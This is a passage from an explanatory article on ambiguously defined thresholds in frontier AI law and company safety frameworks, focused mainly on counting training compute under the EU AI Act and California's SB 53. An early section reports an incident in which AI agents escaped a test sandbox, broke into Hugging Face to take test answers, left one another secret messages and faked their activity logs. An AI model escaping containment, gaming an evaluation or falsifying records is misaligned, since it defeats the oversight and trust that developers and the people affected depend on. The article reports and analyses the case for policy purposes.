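# Ambiguously defined quantities in frontier AI safety thresholds and commitments

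## What are these thresholds, and what would make one definite?

In AI safety policy, a threshold is a level of some quantity that triggers a duty. When a model, company or event crosses it, someone has to act, such as by notifying a regulator, running tests, adding safeguards or withholding a release. Frontier AI thresholds concern the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them. They appear in statutes and in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. The quantities range from the number of arithmetic operations in a training run to the number of people a model might help to kill. Often the text leaves part of the quantity undefined, so two careful readers can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed.

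In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped the sandbox, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to take the answers to the test. California's SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it was "far from clear" whether OpenAI had to report this one.

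The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm of a kind the breach did not cause. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The thresholds for catastrophic risk are numerical: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the statute does not specify how large an increase is material, what level it is measured from, or whose estimate counts. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet. Autonomous hacking increases the harm an agent could do, but so do most improvements in AI, and a break-in with little monetary harm is far from mass casualties.

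Readers of the statute also disagree about its other conditions. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the statute expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. In July, they had too few facts to judge whether there had been deception. In late August, the evaluation nonprofit METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, as Mission Local reported. These findings are considerable evidence of deception, but they don't show whether the "materially increased" condition was met.

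At a hearing on 10 August, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said there that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Interpretations of EU law also differed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that EU rules might not cover the model OpenAI blamed, whereas Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the breach was reportable, though future ones may not be.

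### Why rules use thresholds at all

A legislature worried about dangerous models has to specify which models it means. According to the opening findings of California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature wanted to catch serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A numerical threshold is a simple way to make that distinction. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that the law is also partly a way to gather evidence, and lists which companies it should cover among the choices California still faces in implementing it.

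Companies have a different reason for setting thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's association, argues that thresholds should be set before development starts because decisions about safeguards otherwise risk becoming ad hoc. A developer that has set a threshold in advance also has less room to rationalize a release after seeing the results. That advantage shrinks if the threshold is vague enough to reinterpret.

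Still, one argument for loose thresholds is that AI moves too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) gives this reason for favouring compulsory disclosure as a first step. By the same reasoning, a threshold set at an exact number would soon be out of date.

### Stages of a model, kinds of threshold

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Post-training then shapes its behavior through fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In deployment, people use the model, and every answer uses inference compute, the operations needed to run the model. Two practices make these stages harder to separate. Developers may train a model on synthetic data, which another model produced, and they may use distillation, which trains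 a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

A compute threshold is a set amount of training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. The law review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Regulators chose this quantity because more training compute reliably lowers pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on. The link between compute and practical abilities is real but less smooth. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, adds that compute is also practical to use, because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins and a cloud provider could check it without seeing the model's design.

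Heim also thinks compute is resistant to threshold gaming, which means arranging development or measurement to stay on the favourable side of a threshold without reducing the risk. A developer can change a model's benchmark score without changing its general ability much, but cutting training compute, for a given method, makes the model less capable. Better methods weaken this link over time, which is one reason Heim treats the threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny rather than a final judgement of whether a model is dangerous.

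A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which a framework requires added safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Many of these descriptions refer to uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's success at a task compared with a stated baseline, such as internet search or an older model. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in company frameworks because capability is more closely related to danger than compute is and is easier to test than risk itself.

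Risk or harm thresholds are set on the outcome itself. A complete one pairs a probability with a magnitude, as aviation regulators do when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Frontier AI lacks the long failure records that aviation regulators can work from. The AI texts tend to specify only one of the two. SB 53, for example, sets the magnitude at 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage but describes the probability only as "foreseeable and material". Meta's framework roughly fits this type. It starts from intolerable outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to them, and tests whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

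### The instruments

The table gives the main texts as they stand in December 2026. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the European rules and three of the company frameworks. The New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes definitions and thresholds that closely resemble those of the other two states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the Illinois dates.

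| Instrument | Quantity | Duty it triggers | Status, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations in training; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Notify the federal government; share safety test results | Revoked by President Trump | Heim |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute | Presumption of "high impact capabilities"; notification within two weeks; systemic-risk duties | In force | Rijo |
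| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; developer revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published framework they must follow | In force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | Same operations and revenue lines | Similar duties; incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
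| Illinois SB 315 | Closely tracks California and New York | Similar duties, plus independent audits | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Morrison Foerster |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on biosafety levels | Safeguards matched to the level | Company policy, first published September 2023 | Rijo |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "High" and "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Safeguards matched to the threshold | Company policy, updated April 2025 | Rijo |
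| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Five Critical Capability Levels | Security tiers attached to the levels | Company policy, version 3.1 | Rijo |
| Meta, frontier AI framework | Whether a model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Avoid or mitigate the scenario | Company policy, published February 2025 | Frontier Model Forum |

The bottom four rows began as voluntary promises, but state laws have changed their legal standing. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, [and] comply with" its own framework, and in New York a company that breaks its framework will risk a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. A phrase that a company wrote for itself can therefore be disputed in court. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, already argues that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini,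 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The companies can still rewrite the promise. California requires only that they publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that all four of these developers had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED.

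### What a quantity needs before it can settle a case

An operational definition states the procedure by which anyone can tell whether the condition is met. For a measured quantity, the procedure has to fix these things:

- the object measured: a model, a family of models, a company, or a person working with a model
- the unit
- what is included in the measurement and what is left out
- the baseline, where the quantity is a change or a comparison
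- the method, and how large an error it carries
- the moment of measurement
- who decides, and who may check

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came unusually close to making one threshold definite, the cost of training. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. According to a California Assembly analysis, the developer was to make a reasonable assessment of the cost from the "average market price of cloud compute" when training began. That wording specifies the unit, the method, the date and who decides, so a company that owned its chips, or had bought time on them at a discount, would still have known which price to use.

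SB 53's threshold of "10^26 operations" is less exact than it looks because the statute does not mention synthetic data. The unit is clear, and it covers both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by changing number format. The count "shall include" the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data. A reader who treats the statutory list as complete would count 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. A reader who takes "include" to allow for unlisted items would count 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it. The common research convention counts only the final pretraining run, which gives 7 × 10^25. The EU AI Act explicitly names synthetic data generation.

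The threshold also lacks a specified measurement method and margin of error. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The law partly settles when the threshold applies, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run intending to use enough compute. The developer makes the initial decision about whether it qualifies, and outsiders have trouble checking that decision. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that no current model reaches 10^26. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models near 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a statement from Anthropic that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26, including post-training. These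 claims cannot all describe the same frontier, and nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which models the law covers.

"Meaningful uplift" is more obviously ambiguous. Evaluators could test the bare model or the product with its safeguards on, and the users could be novices or trained biologists. The measure could be the share of people who finish a task, the time they take, or an expert's score for their plans. The baseline can matter most. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with internet search and 15% complete it with a new model. The gain can fairly be described as five percentage points or as 50%. If the comparison group uses last year's model instead and 14% succeed, the gain is one percentage point.

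SB 53 contains something close to a baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer therefore cannot excuse an answer on the grounds that an older chatbot also gives it. But this only tests where information can be found, and a model may help someone a great deal by explaining public information at length. Whether trials can measure that help and how much of it is "meaningful" are separate problems.

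### Vagueness, ambiguity and error

These disputes conflate three different faults that need different fixes. A term is vague when it has no precise boundary. "Materially increased" is vague because some increases clearly count and others clearly don't, but no fact determines where the boundary lies. Someone has to set one or give a named body the authority to judge case by case.

A term is ambiguous when it has several readings, each of which may be precise. "Training compute" could mean the compute used in the final pretraining run or all the compute that went into the model. Adding one sentence to the statute would resolve this, but counting more carefully would not, because people using different readings would be counting different things. "Deceptive" in the incident definition seems both ambiguous and vague. It could require an intention to mislead or only the evasion of a control,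 and either reading has borderline cases.

Measurement error remains even when everyone agrees on what a threshold means. If a developer estimates its total at 9 × 10^25 operations and the estimate could be off by 30% either way, the true figure is between 6.3 × 10^25 and 1.17 × 10^26, a range that includes the 10^26 threshold. Better records would narrow that range. A drafter can state how large an error is tolerable and whether an uncertain estimate should be treated as above or below the threshold, but SB 53's definition of a frontier model specifies neither.

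## How are the operations in a training run counted?

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run, either from the size of the model and its data or from the chips they used and how long they used them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow both methods for the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Heim and three co-authors compared the two in a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Which activities besides the main run belong in the total is a separate question, but even for one run, the figure depends on several choices that the AI Act itself does not settle.

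### Counting from the model

A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers called parameters, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process a token, the computer multiplies the values that represent it by the parameters and adds up the results. This step, called the forward pass, takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N operations per token.

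Training then has to correct the model's errors. In the backward pass, the computer starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers, making two calculations at each one. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the correction can continue to the layer before. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which determines how to adjust them. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations, and the full cycle takes 6N. Over D tokens, the total is:

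training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

A developer can freeze some of a model's parameters, keeping them fixed while training the rest. Heim and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of six, because the training run doesn't need to calculate how to adjust it.

For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU threshold.

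D has to be the number of tokens processed, which can be much larger than the number in the dataset. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trains a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. The Commission puts the training compute at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but using the size of the dataset for D would give less than 10^21. The Commission treats 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so that mistake would put the model outside the category.

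### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no information about the model's design:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Heim and colleagues say it usually ranges from 20% to 60% for language models.

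Suppose the same run occupied 4,000 chips for 65 days, and each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. At full speed the chips would have performed 2.25 × 10^25 operations. At 35% utilisation the total is 7.9 × 10^24, at 40% it is 9.0 × 10^24, and at 45% it is 1.01 × 10^25. The run crosses the EU threshold at about 44.5%. Across the range from 20% to 60%, the total rises from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.35 × 10^25.

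Only one of these figures can be right for a given run. The developer has to forecast utilisation before training but can measure it once training is under way. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the training dates still has to guess the utilisation.

"Utilisation" can also mean the share of time that a chip is busy, which is what monitoring tools report for GPUs, the processors on which most developers train. *FLOP around and find out*, an experiment in estimating compute from outside signals, kept only test runs in which the chips were busy more than 80% of the time. A chip can be busy that often while doing only 40% of the arithmetic it is capable of. The European Commission's formula calls for "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" without defining the term. The formula works only with the share of peak speed, but a developer who used the 80% from a monitoring tool would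 report 1.8 × 10^25 for the example, double the true figure.

*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP: A practical guide to compute accounting* (2026) warns that a vendor's advertised peak speed usually assumes ideal conditions and the least precise number format the chip supports. A developer who trains in a more precise format has to look up the slower speed for that format.

The two methods check each other only if utilisation is measured independently. Developers often calculate it by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by 6N and dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. Putting that utilisation into the hardware formula gives 6ND again, so the two estimates will agree even if the developer has misstated N. An independent measurement has to come from the chips' counters or from something like their power use.

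### Total or active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. With 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it counts only the parameters used for each token, which is a third of the EU threshold, and 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP if it counts all of them, which is six times the threshold.

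The count should include only active parameters, because a parameter that takes no part in a calculation adds no operations. Heim and colleagues count this way, and so do the technical papers. The European Commission's wording has become less helpful. In April 2025, its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) defined the parameters in the formula as those "active per forward pass". The final guidelines define them as the total number of parameters and restrict the formula to "some dense" models, meaning models that use every parameter for every token. The developer of a mixture-of-experts model must instead use the general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. That rule also counts only active parameters, but a reader who overlooks the word "dense" and applies the formula to a mixture-of-experts model will get an answer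 many times too high.

### Attention and long inputs

The 6ND formula leaves out some of the operations in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the same sequence. The number of operations needed to compare tokens depends on the length of the sequence, so it can't be calculated from the number of parameters alone.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of mixture-of-experts models, gives a fuller count that includes the comparisons between tokens. In each layer, these add about 4 × s × d operations per token to the forward pass, where s is the length of the sequence and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. A standard layer has about 12d² parameters, for which the formula counts about 24d² operations per token. The operations it omits therefore equal about s/(6d) of those it counts. For a model with a width of 16,000, that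 is about 8% when sequences are 8,000 tokens long, and about ten times the counted operations when they are a million tokens long.

This figure also depends on whether the developer counts every comparison between tokens. Language models usually let a token draw only on earlier tokens, so about half of the comparisons are unnecessary. A developer who leaves them out of the count gets s/(12d).

The omission has been small for most training so far. Heim and colleagues checked Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mainly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on sequences of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They recommend the detailed count if training shifts mainly to sequences of more than 100,000 tokens.

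The European Commission tries to exclude such cases by allowing the formula only for "large" models. A footnote defines a model as large if it has far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. But a model with a billion parameters would pass that test even with an input of a hundred million tokens, so the test does not exclude the long-input runs for which the formula fails. One twelfth is the right fraction for comparing the input with the model's width, as s/12d shows, so the Commission probably confused width with the number of parameters.

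### Repeated and skipped operations

The forward pass produces intermediate values, called activations, that the backward pass uses. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them later. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the number of operations per token from 6N to 8N. The example run's total would rise from 9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, crossing the threshold.

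The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute both exclude recomputation. The *Issue Brief* does so on the grounds that the extra operations save memory and do not make the model more capable. The parameter method needs no adjustment because it never includes these operations. With the hardware method, developers have to subtract them if the utilisation figure comes from a counter on the chip, which registers repeated operations like any others.

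Sparsity raises the opposite problem, because some Nvidia chips can skip operations when half of the parameters in each small block are zero. Heim and colleagues count only the operations on the non-zero parameters. If the example run had used this pattern throughout, their rule would give 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, while a developer who counted every parameter would report 9 × 10^24. The Commission's annex on training compute does not mention this kind of sparsity. Its general rule points towards counting only the operations the chips performed, though reporting the higher figure would be more cautious.

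### Does an 8-bit operation count the same as a 16-bit one?

Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less precise, but halving the bits typically doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. If the developer in the example switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, the run would take about half as long and still involve 9 × 10^24 operations. If the developer ran the same chips for the full 65 days, they could do about twice as many operations.

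The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same rule because it regards the total number of operations as the main driver of capability. According to Heim and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. Since the threshold is meant to indicate capability, not cost or time, equal counting seems right for these two formats.

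Differences between chips make an operation count less useful as a measure of hardware. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the FLOP is becoming an inconsistent unit as chip designs diverge. Some companies now build a particular model architecture directly into the silicon. The speed ratio between number formats is also changing. In a reply to backslashN's post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov put Nvidia's new Rubin chips at 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An estimate of a run on those chips that assumes the wrong format will be off by about that factor.

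The rule is harder to apply to one-bit models. One such design, BitNet, largely replaces multiplications with additions. Heim and colleagues recommend counting the operations the computer performs, but they then scale the formula by energy use. A BitNet operation takes about 1/38 of the energy of a 16-bit one, so they reduce the formula's factor of 6 to as little as 0.16. The example run would fall to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Weighting operations by energy contradicts their own advice to count all operations equally. Removing every multiplication and keeping every addition would only halve the total, to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

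### How much error the Commission accepts

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can use any method to estimate the number of operations if, in its "best judgement", the estimate is accurate to within 30%. It must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

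The consultation draft was much stricter, presuming an approximation valid if it changed the result by less than 5%, which is also the Frontier Model Forum's figure. That limit would have ruled out using the simple formula for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best-documented large models. A 30% margin is more realistic, particularly for an estimate made before training.

Near the threshold, though, an estimate can be within the permitted margin and still put a model on the wrong side. If the developer in the example forecast 35% utilisation and achieved 45%, it would have reported 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 10.1 × 10^24. The true figure is 29% above the reported one, which is within the 30% margin, but the model was over the threshold. To be confident of staying below 10^25 despite a 30% error, a developer would need an estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24. The annex has no rule for estimates between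 that figure and the threshold.

Heim and colleagues propose requiring developers to report estimates from both methods. In their suggested guidance, the final figure is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that leans towards the smaller number. If the parameter method gives 7 × 10^24 operations and the hardware method gives 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, but the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above it. They chose the harmonic mean for robustness, but a regulator more worried about missing a model than about including one unnecessarily would have reason to prefer the ordinary average or the larger estimate.

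### Complex training runs

Both formulas work best for a single model that trains on text in one continuous run. Image models may apply the same parameters many times to different parts of a picture, so the number of operations depends on the picture's size as well as the number of parameters. Other training procedures involve several interacting models. Heim and colleagues found no standard method for such cases.

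They mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation because it counts the computation used by any technique and reveals less about a company's design. But it counts all activities together, so if a rule excludes one from the total, the developer can't subtract it unless it ran on separate chips. The parameter method can separate activities, but a regulator would need to know the model's architecture, the amount of data and the sequence length, which companies often treat as secrets.

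The hardware method is even harder to apply when tasks share chips. A developer might use the same chip to train one model with 16-bit numbers and run another with 8-bit numbers, and the monitoring tools do not divide utilisation between the two. Heim and colleagues advise using the peak speed for the smaller format. This overstates the total, but overstating is safer than understating for a rule about risk.

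A regulator would also struggle to read a separate log for each chip in a cluster of 100,000, where some piece of hardware fails about every half hour. Heim and colleagues would accept averages for the whole cluster. They also stress that neither method gives the exact number of operations, because software settings and the chips' own instructions affect that number.

### Checking a developer's figure

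Regulators have few ways to check the operation counts that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU AI Act and the revoked US executive order both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

Heim and colleagues suggest first comparing the two estimates. If they differ by more than a factor of ten, or conflict with other information the company has disclosed, the regulator has evidence of a false report. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this test would catch only large discrepancies. A company that performed 1.5 × 10^25 operations and declared 9 × 10^24 would pass. It could also pass by supplying two false estimates that agree.

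Cloud companies could provide better evidence. For billing, they already record how many chips a customer used and for how long. Those records give an upper limit on the size of a run, and a more precise figure would require data on activity inside the cluster. A cloud company's records would miss some or all of a run if the developer used its own data centres or split the run between several providers. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also have to get help from other governments or enforce its law abroad.

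A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its performance. Unusually good performance for the declared compute seems better as a reason to ask questions than as proof of under-reporting, because the company may have better methods.

Meters on the chips would count operations more directly. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and power use, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a company could interfere with them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

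In the meantime, power use might provide an estimate. *FLOP around and find out* tested this by running 88 small training workloads on two older Nvidia chips and estimating the operations from outside signals such as power draw. The best estimator had a median error of 10.4%. On workloads designed to fool it, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations look like one of 8.9 × 10^24. The test also used only two chips, far fewer than the tens of thousands in a large cluster.

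### How far outside estimates can miss

Companies rarely publish operation counts for their leading models, so most public figures come from outsiders. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page explains how the research group estimates figures missing from its database of models, and the group records how confident it is in each estimate. For older models that used integer operations, the database reports the number of those instead of floating-point operations.

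The two methods agree fairly well when the information is good. Heim and colleagues report a comparison of 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to apply both methods, in which the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research found that the estimates usually stayed within a factor of two even when they involved some guesswork.

Estimates are less accurate when less information is available. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, estimates compute from the descriptions that developers post with their models. To allow for differences in architecture, it replaces the 6 in the formula with a number between 5 and 12. For the example run, this gives a range of 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the numbers of parameters and tokens are known exactly.

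For a closed model, an outsider has to guess those as well. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter, and estimated that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4.x models with about 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations. The 6ND formula gives 3.0 × 10^26 from those numbers. After Anthropic put most of its 2026 models at or below 10^26, Nesov's reply to backslashN used about 450 billion active parameters, 60 tokens per active parameter and 16-bit numbers, which gives 7.3 × 10^25. The estimate fell by a factor of four, from well above California's threshold to below it. The new figure is still a guess, because many other combinations would also come to less than 10^26.

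Much smaller errors matter for models near the EU threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to frontier development, roughly estimates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both estimates are below the 10^25 threshold, but if the true figure for gpt-oss-120B were slightly more than twice the estimate, OpenAI would have had to notify the Commission.

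## Which computation belongs to a model's total?

The 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the running example covers only the main training run. A real developer would have used more compute. It might have generated some of the training text with another model, abandoned earlier runs, and trained the model further with reinforcement learning. The main run alone is just below the EU threshold, so whether the model crosses it can depend on which of these other activities count.

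### What the laws add up

Article 51(2) of the AI Act, as the European Commission quotes it, sets the threshold on "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", but does not define "cumulative". Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, includes activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A recital helps courts interpret an article but creates no duty by itself. Recital 111 also does not specify how directly an activity must enhance the model, so it is unclear whether failed experiments count, since developers run those to improve a model too.

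The Commission's 2025 guidelines fill the gap with a general rule that developers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission considers a complete list infeasible, so it gives examples of what counts and what doesn't, and warns that the list of exclusions may change. This rule applies only to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which indicates a general-purpose model, the Commission counts only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", so the same model can have two different totals.

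California's SB 53 has shorter wording. In AGORA's copy, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The statute doesn't define "original training run" or "material", and whether the list is complete is open to dispute. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend any updates to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027.

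| Computation | Does the Commission count it towards 10^25? | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data are publicly accessible | No mention |
| Generating data that the developer then discards | Yes, if it selected its training data from them | No mention |
| Failed and exploratory runs | No | No mention |
| Reinforcement-learning attempts | Yes, under the general rule | Includes "reinforcement learning", without detail |
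| Training the teacher model in distillation | No | No mention |
| Training models that the developer later merges | Yes | No mention |
| Further training of the company's own older model | Yes | Includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" |

### Synthetic data

Suppose that 3 trillion of the example's 15 trillion training tokens came from another model with 100 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter, generating those tokens took 2 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^12 = 0.6 × 10^24 operations. This raises the total to 9.6 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. But developers often generate more text than they need and keep the best of it. If this developer generated 12 trillion tokens and discarded three quarters, generation took 2.4 × 10^24 operations and the total is 1.14 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

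The Commission counts the computation used to generate tokens that are later discarded. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the best 10.

It does not count compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because a developer may be unable to distinguish synthetic text from other public text. That is sensible for text collected from the internet, but the guidelines do not specify who must have published the data, or when. If the developer in the example put its synthetic data online, its total would apparently fall back to 9 × 10^24, even though the model had not changed. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, also favour exempting open resources, but suggest that regulators could still count anything the developer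 itself released shortly before development began, for instance within six months.

The guidelines also don't explain how to treat a dataset used for several models. If the same 3 trillion tokens are used for five models, the full 2.4 × 10^24 operations might count toward each model's total, or only a fifth of them might. The Commission's reasoning about the 100 samples suggests counting the full amount, since the developer needed all the generated text for each model.

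### Can developers isolate this computation?

Technology companies objected to the rule during the consultation. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission filed in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the rule. According to the submission, developers rarely put a whole synthetic dataset into the final training mixture, and isolating the computation used to produce the portion they include is "technically infeasible".

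Heim and colleagues also recommended leaving out most synthetic data, but mainly because a developer can store such data and train many models on them, which makes them more like a dataset than a step in training one model. When people write text for training, their work adds nothing to a model's total. Counting the computation behind synthetic data would also be hard in practice, because an auditor can't reliably tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic, and a developer that buys the data may not know how many samples the seller rejected. UltraFeedback, a public set of examples for teaching models human preferences, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that have not disclosed their compute. Heim and colleagues conceded, however, that recital 111 explicitly lists synthetic data generation, which left the Commission little room to exclude it.

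The objection is strong for purchased data and fragments of old datasets, but weaker for data that a company generates itself in bulk. The company can record the tokens generated or the chip time used, and it doesn't have to trace which samples it kept, because discarded samples count too. The Commission's consultation draft also allowed "reasonable estimates" where precise information was impractical to obtain, and the final version has the 30% margin of error. In the example, leaving out all 2.4 × 10^24 operations of generation would understate the total by 27% of the reported 9 × 10^24, which is within that margin. Leaving out an activity that the guidelines include would still break the rule, but the Commission could not detect it from the size of the error alone.

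Casper and colleagues argue that narrow accounting gives developers a reason to move work into whatever the count omits. For example, a developer could choose its data to suit the rule, because machine-written data take a lot of computation but little money, while human-written data take a lot of money but no computation. They propose counting all the resources the developer uses upstream of the final system, with reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, and requiring an itemised report that an auditor can check. The developer would then have to explain any omission. Companies would also have to give regulators more sensitive information, which Casper and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback.

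### Failed runs and experiments

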